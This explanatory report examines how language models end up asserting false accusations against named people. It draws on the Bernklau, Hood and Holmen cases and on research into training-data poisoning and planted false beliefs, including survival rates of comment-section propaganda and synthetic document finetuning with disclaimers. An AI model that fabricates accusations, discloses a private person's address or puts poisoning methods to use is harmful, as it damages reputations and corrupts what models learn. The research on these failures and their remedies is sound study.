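# How rumours and hypotheticals about real people become claims that language models assert

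## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. They write by predicting, piece by piece, which text is likely to come next, and they learn to do this from an enormous amount of text, much of it web pages. That text often mentions real people in rumours, accusations that a court later threw out, questions, "what if" scenarios and denials, rather than in plain statements of fact. When a user asks a chatbot about a named person, the answer sometimes presents such a passage as fact, and sometimes contains an accusation that nobody ever made.

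In 2024, Martin Bernklau, who had reported for decades on trials in and around Tübingen, in southern Germany, typed his name and town into Copilot to see how the chatbot would present his articles. Copilot falsely described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reported that the false descriptions came from cases Bernklau had covered, and that each fitted a defendant. Copilot also gave his real address and telephone number and, on request, directions to his home.

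Bernklau had little luck getting the answers corrected. Prosecutors in Tübingen declined to bring charges because no real person had authored the accusations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. The false answers disappeared after the Bavarian data protection office contacted Microsoft, but Bernklau told The Register that this lasted three days (*Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered*, 2024). Copilot then seemed to block his name, though he said the output had been "changing daily, even hourly, for three months". The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 16 August 2024 (*Microsoft Copilot Falsely Accuses Journalist Martin Bernklau of Crimes*), but his account suggests that this is probably closer to the first press reports than to the first false answer. His first attempt at legal action failed,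 according to Ibrahim's report for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (2026). Other people have sued in the United States, and European courts have begun to rule on related disputes. In LG München I (2026), the Munich regional court treated Google's AI-written search overviews as Google's own content.

### Where a model's statements come from

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of building a model. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word or part of a word with what actually followed, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual text slightly more likely. It repeats this across the whole corpus, which for ChatGPT's early models ran to hundreds of billions of words. No step checks whether a sentence is true. Traces of very many pages overlap in the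 same numbers instead of being stored page by page, so nobody can simply look up where a statement about Bernklau came from.

Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions, declines others and keeps to a certain tone. Researchers also use it to plant a chosen falsehood in a model and study the effects.

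Retrieval happens later, when somebody asks a question. The system searches the web and gives the model the pages it finds, which the model uses to write its answer. The numbers fixed in training do not change. Copilot worked partly in this way. Bernd Korz, the head of the video company alugha, explained in a German television interview about the case that Microsoft combines Bing's search results with ChatGPT. An answer can therefore draw on training, the search results, or both.

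### What "belief" means here

Researchers often write that a model "believes" a claim. A model belief is a claim that the model asserts across differently worded questions, uses in related tasks and keeps when a user challenges it. The term does not imply that the model has inner experience. All three conditions matter because a model can meet the easiest one and nearly fail another.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether models that state a planted falsehood also use it in other tasks. They trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matched truthful ones. When asked the factual question directly, the models trained on false documents chose the falsehood 95.8 to 100% of the time. They also played Guess the Capital, a card game in which a fixed rule converts a model's factual answers into a choice that earns a score.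 In the game, they made choices that followed the falsehood only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthfully trained models did. The direct question alone would have suggested that the falsehood was firmly established. Because the game was about capitals and not people, it leaves open how far a planted accusation against a named person would affect other answers, such as a model's advice on whether to hire them.

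Their other experiment, which comes closer to rumour, used Facebook posts with a misleading claim about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Models trained on the false posts asserted that police had arrested people for arson even where they no longer reproduced the posts' inflated number of arrests. Misleading wording alone produced this assertion, even when the training text kept the count at 24 instead of inflating it. The posts concerned an unnamed group, so extending the result to individuals is an inference.

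By this standard, nobody has shown that Copilot "believed" anything about Bernklau. He challenged it once by asking whether he really was a convicted father, and it kept to the false story. But a single follow-up in the same conversation is a weak test, because the earlier answer was still part of the input.

### Five routes to a false statement

The common word for all such errors, hallucination, is too broad. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses it for any plausible but non-factual content. "Intrinsic" hallucinations contradict the text that a user or system gave the model, and "extrinsic" ones conflict with the training data or with reality. Cossio also defines the term formally. Let *f*(*s*) be the one correct answer to a question *s*, and *h*[*i*](*s*) the model's answer after training stage *i*. The model hallucinates if, at every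 stage *i*, there is some *s* for which *h*[*i*](*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*). A theorem shows that, for any computable model, one can construct a truth function *f* for which the model hallucinates in this sense.

That theorem guarantees that some errors will occur, but it does not give their rate or imply that any particular false accusation was unavoidable. The broad definition also groups a model that accurately repeats a mistaken newspaper story with one that makes up a crime. A narrower definition is more useful for tracing a claim to its origin. In this sense, a hallucination is a false statement that a model produces and that appears in no source.

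With that in hand, it is possible to separate five routes. The people in the worked examples below are invented.

The simplest case is a model repeating a false source. Suppose a local newspaper mixes up two shops and reports that inspectors closed Dora Pellwick's bakery because of rats. A chatbot then states this as fact. It has copied the report correctly, but the report was wrong. Models may also write such sources. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, describe a clickbait site that placed Reuben Binns, an Oxford academic, at Cambridge and attributed to him a quotation he did not recall giving. They assume that a language model wrote it, but say they have no proof. Once the quotation is on a web page, later models can use it like any other source.

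In other cases, a chatbot asserts a claim that its source mentions but does not assert. An epistemic marker is wording or punctuation that shows whether, and how firmly, a writer asserts a claim, such as "allegedly", "what if", a question mark or "this is false". Suppose a forum thread has the title "Did Anselm Krohl burn down his own boathouse?" and every reply explains that he did not. If a chatbot answers that Krohl burned down his boathouse, it has repeated the claim without the markers. Whether to call this a hallucination is partly a matter of taste, because the claim does appear in the thread, though nobody there asserts it.

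Conflation means merging facts about two people, or giving a person the role of someone else in the same story. For example, if one Mirela Tossard is a dentist and another, in a different city, is an accountant with a fraud conviction, a chatbot might describe a dentist with a fraud conviction. Binns and Edwards cite a real case in which a chatbot attributed a convicted terrorist's acts to Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert with the same name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) shows that the pattern is easy to reproduce with real names. It draws 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the subjects that share a name (4.6 per name on average). Models asked for biographies could produce paragraphs in which each claim was true but the person described did not exist, so checking each sentence separately would not reveal the error.

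A language model can swap a person's role in an event without confusing them with someone of the same name. Prakash (2023), in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*, reported on Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely presented as a culprit in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Bernklau's false criminal record is the same kind of error, with the reporter presented as the defendant.

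In pure invention, a chatbot makes up a claim about someone from almost no information. For example, a user might ask who Odran Fipps is, and the chatbot might say that he went bankrupt and give a date, even though there is almost nothing about him on the web. In a far worse case, ChatGPT falsely said that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, had killed two of his sons. Invented claims are usually mixed with correct details, though. Holmen told the BBC, for *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that ChatGPT got the age gap between his sons roughly right. Such details make a false story more convincing to anyone who knows the person slightly.

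The remaining route is misreading a retrieved page. For example, a search returns an accurate article headed "Clerk Vera Hallin sues Norström Bank", and the chatbot answers that Norström Bank has sued Vera Hallin. This is in a sense conflation, but it is distinct because it happens while the model has the correct text available. The routes also overlap in other ways, since a model can drop an "allegedly" during training or while summarising a page it has just fetched.

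### Why the route matters

Each route leaves different traces, and a repair that suits one can be useless for another.

| Route | What an investigator would find | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a false source | A page that states the claim outright | Correcting the page, then updating the search index or the model |
| Dropping an epistemic marker | Pages that raise, question or deny the claim | Training or answering methods that preserve the qualification |
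| Conflation | True facts about different people, or about different roles in one story | Keeping identities and roles apart |
| Pure invention | No page with the claim, and often details that change between answers | A model that declines to answer or looks the person up |
| Misreading a retrieved page | A fetched page that contradicts the answer | Checking the answer against the page |

Bernklau's reports were accurate, so there was no false article to correct, and heise online pointed out that even giving the chatbot those reports as sources would not fix the error. In Holmen's case, the developer changed how ChatGPT looks for information. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI failures, records that ChatGPT now searches current news articles. Search is a sensible remedy when a model invents claims about an obscure person, but it offers much less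 protection when a model misreads its sources. Copilot already had a search engine behind it when it produced the false answers about Bernklau.

The evidence is mixed on whether Copilot's false answers about Bernklau came from pretraining or retrieval. In Nieman Lab, the computing lecturer Simon Thorne gives an explanation that points to pretraining. Bernklau's name appeared near words about abuse, violence and fraud in many articles, so those became the most probable words to follow it. Thorne can only presume that the articles were in the training data, because the companies do not disclose it. A test by Bernklau points to retrieval. He entered the name and town of a criminal judge he knew, and Copilot falsely named the judge as the perpetrator in a case that the judge had decided a few weeks earlier. Pretraining takes place well before a model's release, so it could hardly have included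 news that recent. Copilot almost certainly found a report of the judgment by searching and then swapped the roles as it wrote. The ages in the false answers about Bernklau fit either explanation. In the television report he read out one answer that gave his age as 54 and another that gave it as 37, as if Copilot had copied whole descriptions of different defendants. It could have copied them from an article it fetched or from one that the model had memorised.

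The Decoder found that Copilot's citations included videos about the Nuremberg trials and about a footballer singing the national anthem. Of the four linked videos that The Decoder described, only one came from Bernklau.

Even when Copilot says that Bernklau is innocent, a user who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it comes from a rule Microsoft added or from an ordinary search result. Thorne reports that Microsoft built an automatic response explaining his innocence. The Decoder asked Copilot after the story broke, received much the same explanation, and traced it to the broadcaster SWR's coverage. Perplexity, a rival search-based service, gave a similar answer based on the same coverage. Microsoft may well have added a rule by the time Thorne wrote.

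Developers can test how often such statements appear. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports two such tests of the open model Apertus. One asked for information about private individuals, and the other used a two-stage prompt to try to draw out claims about a lawsuit that did not exist. The model refused to describe the person in the great majority of cases. It rejected the nonexistent lawsuit almost always, except in the one low-resource language tested, meaning a language with little text available for training. These tests involving named people show that a safeguard can hold in some languages but weaken in another. They don't show how the failures arose. To find that out, researchers need to know what text a model was trained on, so most of them use training text they have written or chosen themselves.

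## How training text ties a name to a claim

### From a comment thread to the training corpus

A rumour can affect a model through pretraining only if the page carrying it gets into the training corpus. Developers usually start from a crawl of the web, extract the plain text of each page and filter out duplicates, spam and badly written text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a reader's comment would get through these steps. They were concerned with deliberate manipulation, in which somebody uses software to post a claim under thousands of articles, but ordinary gossip in a comment section takes the same path.

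They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many training corpora draw on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they put their planted text into archived copies of the pages. They then ran the copies through the tools behind Dolma 3, an openly published corpus. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the corpus:

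0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

That is small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. None of the filters checks whether a comment is true. The comments already on the pages passed the filters slightly more often than the planted ones (7.2%), so the estimate probably isn't too high for ordinary rumours. But the estimate depends on one set of tools, and a company with a private corpus may remove comments altogether.

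### What the training loss rewards

Once a text is in the corpus, training adjusts the model to predict it. The next-token loss measures how badly the model does:

`L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)`

A token is a word or part of a word. Here `x_t` is the token at position *t*, `x_<t` is all the text before it, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The lower this probability, the more the token adds to the loss, and a token predicted with certainty adds nothing.

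Suppose a corpus contains two texts about Mara Ellison, an invented councillor: the question "Did Mara Ellison take bribes?" and the statement "Mara Ellison took bribes." For simplicity, each word or punctuation mark counts as one token, the loss covers only the tokens after her name, and training changes only the probability of "bribes", from 0.01 to 0.20. All the probabilities are made up.

| Tokens after the name | Probabilities before | Loss before | Probabilities after | Loss after |
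|---|---|---|---|---|
| take / bribes / ? | 0.10, 0.01, 0.90 | 7.01 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.90 | 4.02 |
| took / bribes / . | 0.05, 0.01, 0.50 | 8.29 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 | 5.30 |

The same change lowers the loss on the word "bribes" from 4.61 to 1.61 in both the question and the accusation. The formula has no term for whether the writer asserted the claim.

This example shows a pressure on the model but does not prove that the model comes to believe anything about Ellison. Each prediction depends on all the preceding text, so a model could learn that "bribes" is likely after "Did Mara Ellison take" and unlikely after "Mara Ellison took". If the next line of the thread is "No, the inquiry cleared her", the model also lowers its loss by learning to predict the denial. But the same internal numbers produce all of these predictions, so an adjustment made for the question can also change the prediction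 for the statement. If training on the question alone raised the probability of "bribes" in the statement from 0.01 to 0.05, the model would have moved towards an accusation that nobody had made. Researchers have studied how far this happens by, for example, attaching disclaimers to false claims.

Graf and colleagues measured a similar shift with brands instead of people. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) on web text that included a little planted material favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In one version of the material, someone asked whether something they had heard about a company was true, and the reply confirmed it. The researchers then checked which company's name the model assigned a higher probability in otherwise identical sentences. Without planted text, the largest model assigned the favoured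 company the higher probability 52.5% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when planted question-and-answer exchanges made up 0.1% of the training tokens, and to 63.7% when they made up only 0.001%.

Finetuning the models on ordinary chat data removed most of the effect. At the highest dose, the largest model then preferred the favoured company 54.0% of the time, against 51.3% for a finetuned model that had seen no planted text. The doses were also large compared with the usual amount of gossip about a private person. For the largest model, 0.001% of the training text is about half a million tokens, or thousands of comments. A single forum thread about somebody like Ellison would have far less influence, at least on a model of this kind.

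### How a model recalls a stored fact

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Two studies of early GPT models produced the standard account of how these parts produce an answer about a named person.

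Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a language model recalls facts. They gave the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then ran the prompt again with noise added to the name, so that the model could no longer identify the subject. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its original value. If this made the right answer more likely, that state had helped the model recall the fact.

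Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this came from the MLPs, whose contribution at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall stored properties of a subject when the model reaches the end of its name.

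Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information travels from the name to the answer by blocking attention between chosen positions. They describe three steps. First, the early MLPs add many associated words to the representation of the name's last token. Next, information about which fact is needed, such as an owner or a birthplace, moves to the final position. Attention in the upper layers then uses that information to select one of the associated words. Blocking attention from the final position to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

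For the American football player Joe Montana, the associated words included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Geva and colleagues counted how many of the top 50 words for each subject also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject, and found that close to half did. This test counts any distinctive word from a passage about someone, however the passage connects the person to it, so "fraud" would count for a journalist who covered swindlers as well as for a swindler. The mechanism therefore fits Simon Thorne's explanation of Copilot's false answers about the reporter Martin Bernklau, which is that crime words became attached to his name. But Geva and colleagues examined only prompts that the models completed correctly, so they did not observe cases where the final step produced the wrong word.

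Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests on 17 models from several families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*. Early MLPs mattered most in the GPT and Llama models, as expected, but early attention layers contributed more in the Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) departs further from the idea of a single storage site, as its title indicates. If recall is redundant, an engineer who finds one path from a name to an accusation cannot assume it is the only one.

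### Frequent companions, right and wrong

If prediction ties names to words, a model should produce a fact more readily when more pages mention its parts together. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues tested this on trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

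Questions about rare facts might be harder for other reasons, so the researchers also trained a smaller model twice, once on a full corpus and once without the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had matched many documents, which suggests that those documents caused the earlier success. But when the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only 33% gave enough information to answer the question. Another 27% gave something relevant, and the remaining 40% only mentioned both names.

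The same statistic also predicts errors. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, asked the open model GPT-J to complete simple facts and compared its mistakes with how often words appeared together in its training corpus. In 38% of the failures, GPT-J's answer shared more documents with the subject than the right answer did. The share reached 95% among facts whose right answer ranked lowest by this count. For example, GPT-J gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London instead of Detroit, and his name shared 246 documents with London but only 19 with Detroit. It also gave Yutaka Abe's place of death as Tokyo instead of Kyoto. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but they were still less accurate when the subject and the right answer shared fewer documents.

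Co-occurrence explains both knowledge and error, because the word that appears most often with a name is usually, but not always, the right answer. Kang and Choi tested a method that used no language model and only counted the documents in which two terms appeared together. It recalled about 60% of the facts when they limited the choices to plausible answers, which was as good as GPT-J. A shortcut that works so often is easy to learn and lowers the loss. It fails when the frequent word describes someone else in the story, as it does for reporters, judges, victims and witnesses.

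Co-occurrence explains only part of how a model learns a fact. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, went back to points in the training of OLMo 2, an open model family, just before the model learned certain facts. They changed the next batch of documents and resumed training. Replacing the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact reduced learning, and moving such documents into an earlier batch made the model learn sooner. But even with those documents replaced, accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either half, up to 44% of the batch. By analogy, deleting every page where a person's name appears near an accusation might weaken the model's association between the two without removing it.

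Whether a model confirms a relationship between two people can also depend on which person the question names first. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, counted how often names appeared in Dolma, the 11-terabyte corpus released with the OLMo models. They then asked OLMo2-32B to confirm marriages and sibling relationships in both directions. The model might recognise that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but fail to recognise the reverse. For couples in which one name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other at most 1,000 times, it confirmed 70.9% of marriages when the question started with the famous spouse and 45.0% when it started with the obscure one. When both names were common, the gap disappeared. He and colleagues suspect that famous people more often come first in sentences, so the model is trained more on that order.

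All of those relationships were true, so the study doesn't show how readily OLMo would learn a false one. If rumours follow the same pattern, though, someone who checks a chatbot using only their own name could miss a claim that appears when a user asks about a better-known person in the rumour.

Newer and larger models remember more, but they still recall topics better when their training data covers them often. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models' accuracy in recalling scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve, based on the model's size and how often its training data covers the topic. At the bottom of the curve, models fill in a familiar template with made-up details. The curve explained about 60% of the variation among 16 models, so much still depends on other factors. Greater size mainly extends recall to rarer topics. A larger model could therefore invent less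 about a person whom few pages mention, but also recall more of what those pages contain, including gossip.

### Fluent answers that fail in reasoning

A model that completes "Mara Ellison took" with "bribes" may have learned that Ellison took bribes, or only that those words go together. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, devised a way to tell the difference. They invented countries, cities and animals that the cities were famous for, so that no model could know the facts beforehand. They then finetuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on two kinds of text. The narrative kind stated each fact in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The other kind only implied it. For example, the text might assign a colour to each of several cities and then say that the capital of Andoria has the colour green. Because the right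 city appeared alongside several wrong ones, co-occurrence alone would not reveal the answer.

They then used two probability ratios. The comparison ratio divides the probability of the right city by that of a wrong one after "The capital city of Andoria is". The negation ratio divides the probability of the right city after "is" by its probability after "is not". A model that has learned the fact should score well above 1 on both. Models trained on the narrative text had high comparison ratios but negation ratios close to 1, meaning they gave "Copperton" about the same probability whether the sentence affirmed or denied that it was the capital.

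Llama 3 8B answered 100% of simple, direct questions correctly after either the narrative or the indirect training, so those questions did not reveal a difference between the two. When it had to combine two facts, for example to name the animal for which the capital of Andoria is famous, it scored 38.8% after the narrative training and 92.5% after the indirect training. On multiple-choice questions it scored 58.2% and 98.8%. The narrative training had therefore taught it only a little beyond word association.

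Zhang and colleagues also found that the two kinds of knowledge depend on different layers. Resetting the middle layers to their state before finetuning damaged the narrative models' simple answers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third of the layers. Meng and colleagues' layer 15 of 48 is also in the lowest third, so the two results are closer than they seem. Zhang and colleagues' finding does mean that a model's success at completing a sentence, which the early recall studies tested, is weak evidence that it can use the fact.

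The narrative models passed the direct-question test for model belief but did badly on related tasks, much as Tian and Rizoiu's models did in their card game. These were small finetuning runs on fictional places, whereas pretraining exposes a model to far more varied wordings of a well-known fact. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this variety may be why models can reason with what they learn in pretraining. A rumour about an obscure person is more likely to appear in a few similar wordings, which would favour a shallow link. A shallow link can still harm the person, because a user who asks what Mara Ellison did and gets the answer "took bribes" has read the accusation, whether or not the model could have used it to decide if she may stand for office.

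### The case of Brian Hood

ChatGPT falsely presented Brian Hood, the whistleblower in a bribery scandal, as an offender, which looks like an error of association. Binns and Edwards write that Hood sued OpenAI and that the suit apparently ended in February 2024, but the April 2023 Reuters report they cite describes him as preparing to sue.

Accurate articles about Hood would have put his name close to words such as "bribery", "charged" and "guilty". A count like the one by Kandpal and colleagues would include each article as another document linking Hood to bribery, whatever role it gave him. A model that had learned the link but not his role could then produce the false answer even if all its sources were correct.

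Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that this happened. The company has not published ChatGPT's training corpus, so researchers can't count the articles or rule out a page that made the false claim directly. There are other possible explanations. For example, most people named in reports of bribery trials are defendants, so a model that had learned little about Hood's role might have called him one too. Testing these explanations would require changing the articles and retraining the model, which OpenAI has since replaced.

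### Tracing an answer to its training text

With an open corpus, researchers can do much better. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares an answer from an OLMo model with all of the model's training data, about 3.2 billion documents. It works through the following steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch cannot run past the end of a sentence.
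2. It keeps the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest words, since a match on "according to the" reveals nothing.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining stretch.
4. It merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how closely their words match the prompt and the answer.

The search is fast because the tool uses an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Finding a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary. The tool takes about four and a half seconds to process an answer of average length. For most web documents, the user can also open the surrounding text and see the original address.

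To test a case like Hood's, an investigator would ask an OLMo model about the person and trace any false accusation in the answer. The presence or absence of matching pages would help to show which route the claim took. A failed search is only weak evidence that the model invented the claim, because exact matching can miss a page that words it differently. A page that says "the councillor took bribes" shares only part of its wording with "Ellison took bribes". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this weakness in computer code. When the researchers renamed the variables in a snippet, each new name broke a match. OLMoTrace could still trace very short passages, but it did much worse than a rival method on those longer than 15 tokens. The investigator would therefore also need to search the corpus for every page that mentions the person,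 under any description.

Liu and colleagues warn that even an exact match does not show that a page caused the answer. The model might have produced the same sentence without it. A stronger test, which Nadkarni and colleagues used, is to replace the suspect pages, repeat that part of the training and see whether the accusation disappears. They had to repeat each run several times because even identical data gave slightly different models. If the accusation disappeared, this would show that accurate articles can lead OLMo to describe a whistleblower as an offender. It would also make the same explanation more plausible for ChatGPT, especially as He and colleagues also found their famous-name effect in Llama and Qwen models, but it could not establish what happened in Hood's case.

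## What training does with rumours, hypotheticals, questions and disclaimers

A model trains on the question mark, "allegedly" or denial that accompanies an accusation, so it could learn that the accusation is unproven or disputed. Researchers have tested this most directly by writing false documents, labelling them as false and training a model on them.

### How deep a planted falsehood goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, usually one at a time. Their main method was synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. For each fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. Another model turned this description into documents such as news articles, textbook passages and academic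 papers. The training set for one fact contained 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the finetuned model tended to bring up the planted claim in answers to unrelated questions.

Slocum and colleagues then measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts:

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
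- Robustness is whether the claim survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that its recent training had been false, asked it to find the errors in a text repeating the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.
- Internal representation is whether the model processes the claim as it processes true statements. To find out, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that sort statements into true and false using the model's internal numbers. A stricter version searched for any single pattern that would separate planted falsehoods from real knowledge.

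The results depended on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

| Group | Example (all false) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Deep belief, and even the strict probe took the claims for true |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Deep belief, and three of five claims passed the strict probe |
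| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | The model mostly used and defended the claims, but the strict probe detected them |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The model used some claims but often gave them up under scrutiny |

The model trained on the gravity claim, for example, used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Extra reasoning made little difference. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, switched partway through between treating a claim as true and treating it as false in at most about 10% of cases.

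The golfer claim matters most here because it concerns a named person. General knowledge about the world rules out an inverse cube law, but it doesn't rule out that a particular person changed jobs, fell ill or faced a criminal charge, so false claims about people will usually fall in the plausible groups. Slocum and colleagues also found that, on most of their measures, the probability the model gave a false claim before finetuning explained about 60% of the variation in how well the claim took hold. It is less clear whether an accusation of crime would take hold as easily as a claim about a career move, since developers also train chat models to be careful about such accusations.

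Belief usually appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, far more than the gossip written about most people. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single text, the model answered direct questions about the claim just as readily but used the claim much less in indirect tasks. This fits the shallow learning that Zhang and colleagues saw with their invented cities, and a rumour that sites copy from one another may have the same effect.

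### Disclaimers and pretending

Slocum and colleagues report in an appendix that they repeated the training with warnings attached. The shortest was a one-sentence notice that the document was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. They also tried an instruction to pretend that the claim was true.

| What accompanied the false claim | Format | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
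| A notice that the document is false | Documents | Weaker only for egregious claims |
| The notice plus a list of the false parts | Documents | Weaker only for egregious claims |
| A notice that the text is a fake from "Makebelievistan" | Documents | Weaker only for egregious claims |
| A notice in the user's question or in the assistant's answer | Chats | Weaker only for egregious claims |
| A summary of the claim and an instruction to pretend it is true | Documents | None for egregious claims, and weaker on one test for the others |
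| A false account and an instruction to pretend it is true | Chats | None |

When Slocum and colleagues showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and classified the contents as false. Yet training on the same documents still taught it the more plausible claims. The researchers offer two explanations, which their experiment can't distinguish. Either the model does not use its ability to judge documents during training, or it detects the falsehood and learns the claim anyway.

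The training loss suggests why models learn a claim despite a disclaimer, though the researchers did not test this explanation. A disclaimer takes up a sentence or a paragraph, and the document then treats the claim as true for hundreds of words. Learning the claim lowers the loss on those words. The disclaimer doesn't reduce that benefit, because it doesn't change the words that follow.

In the chat version of pretending, each training conversation began with a system prompt, a set of instructions that labelled the account as false and told the model to act as if it were true. When the researchers removed the system prompt before testing, the model no longer asserted the claim. They think training changed the part of the model that plays roles and left its ordinary, truthful behaviour alone. They inferred this from the model's answers and did not trace the changes inside it.

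Another explanation is that the system prompt contained the whole false account, so the model could predict its lines from the prompt without storing the claim. This can't fully explain the result, because the longer disclaimers also summarised the false account and did not prevent belief. The format also seems to matter, since the instruction to pretend worked only partly in documents, which is also the format of web pages.

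These tests concern texts that carry a warning at the top but otherwise assert the claim flatly. A satirical article with a small notice and a false story under a fact-checker's banner both fit that description. A cautious news report instead qualifies the claim in the sentence that makes it, often through the choice of verb.

### "Charged", "arrested" and "convicted"

Tian and Rizoiu tested such a choice of words in their bushfire experiment. In January 2020, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences. Some of these people received only cautions. Police had charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson.

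Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on text that included 100 passages from the misleading posts, which made up 1.76% of the total. (The paper's appendix identifies the model as Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the main text names Qwen3.5.) They trained other copies with corrected posts or neutral text instead. They trained each version three times and asked each resulting model 12 questions, ten of which did not mention arson. After the misleading posts, 15 of 36 answers asserted arson arrests, with between 2 and 8 of the 12 answers doing so in each run. The total was 3 of 36 after corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Requests for a public briefing produced the claim most often, in seven of nine answers after the misleading posts.

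The posts had changed both the number of people and the legal action against them, so a second experiment varied these separately. Models trained on the phrase "arrests for arson" falsely asserted arson arrests in 7 of 12 answers when the text gave the correct count of 24, and in 8 of 12 when it gave the inflated count of 183. When the text described people charged over alleged deliberate fires, no answers asserted arson arrests at either count. Models trained on this accurate wording described the 24 people as charged in at least half of their answers, while models trained on the arrest wording never did.

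A model can therefore learn a distinct relationship from a legal verb in its training text. Suppose prosecutors have charged Mara Ellison, the invented councillor, with taking bribes, and several websites carelessly write that a court convicted her. By analogy, a model trained on those sites could learn that she was convicted even if every date and sum in them is right. Somebody who checked only the dates and sums in the model's answer would miss the error. The word "accused" carries a different risk because it may refer to a formal indictment or to a neighbour's complaint.

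Training on accurate passages helped, but the model learned the verb more often than the whole qualified statement. Tian and Rizoiu also counted answers that gave the full account, including the right number of people and the fact that the offences were unproven. Only 1 of 12 answers did so, even after training on accurate passages. This evidence is thin, with 12 answers for each condition and one story about an unnamed group. The comparison is also between arrests and charges, neither of which means guilt, so it doesn't measure how often a model turns a learned charge into a conviction.

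### Reading a hedge

Models do much better when the qualified text is in the prompt. Tian and Rizoiu put the correct legal categories into the prompt for models they had trained on misleading posts. None of the 12 answers repeated the arrest claim, but three still gave the wrong number of charges.

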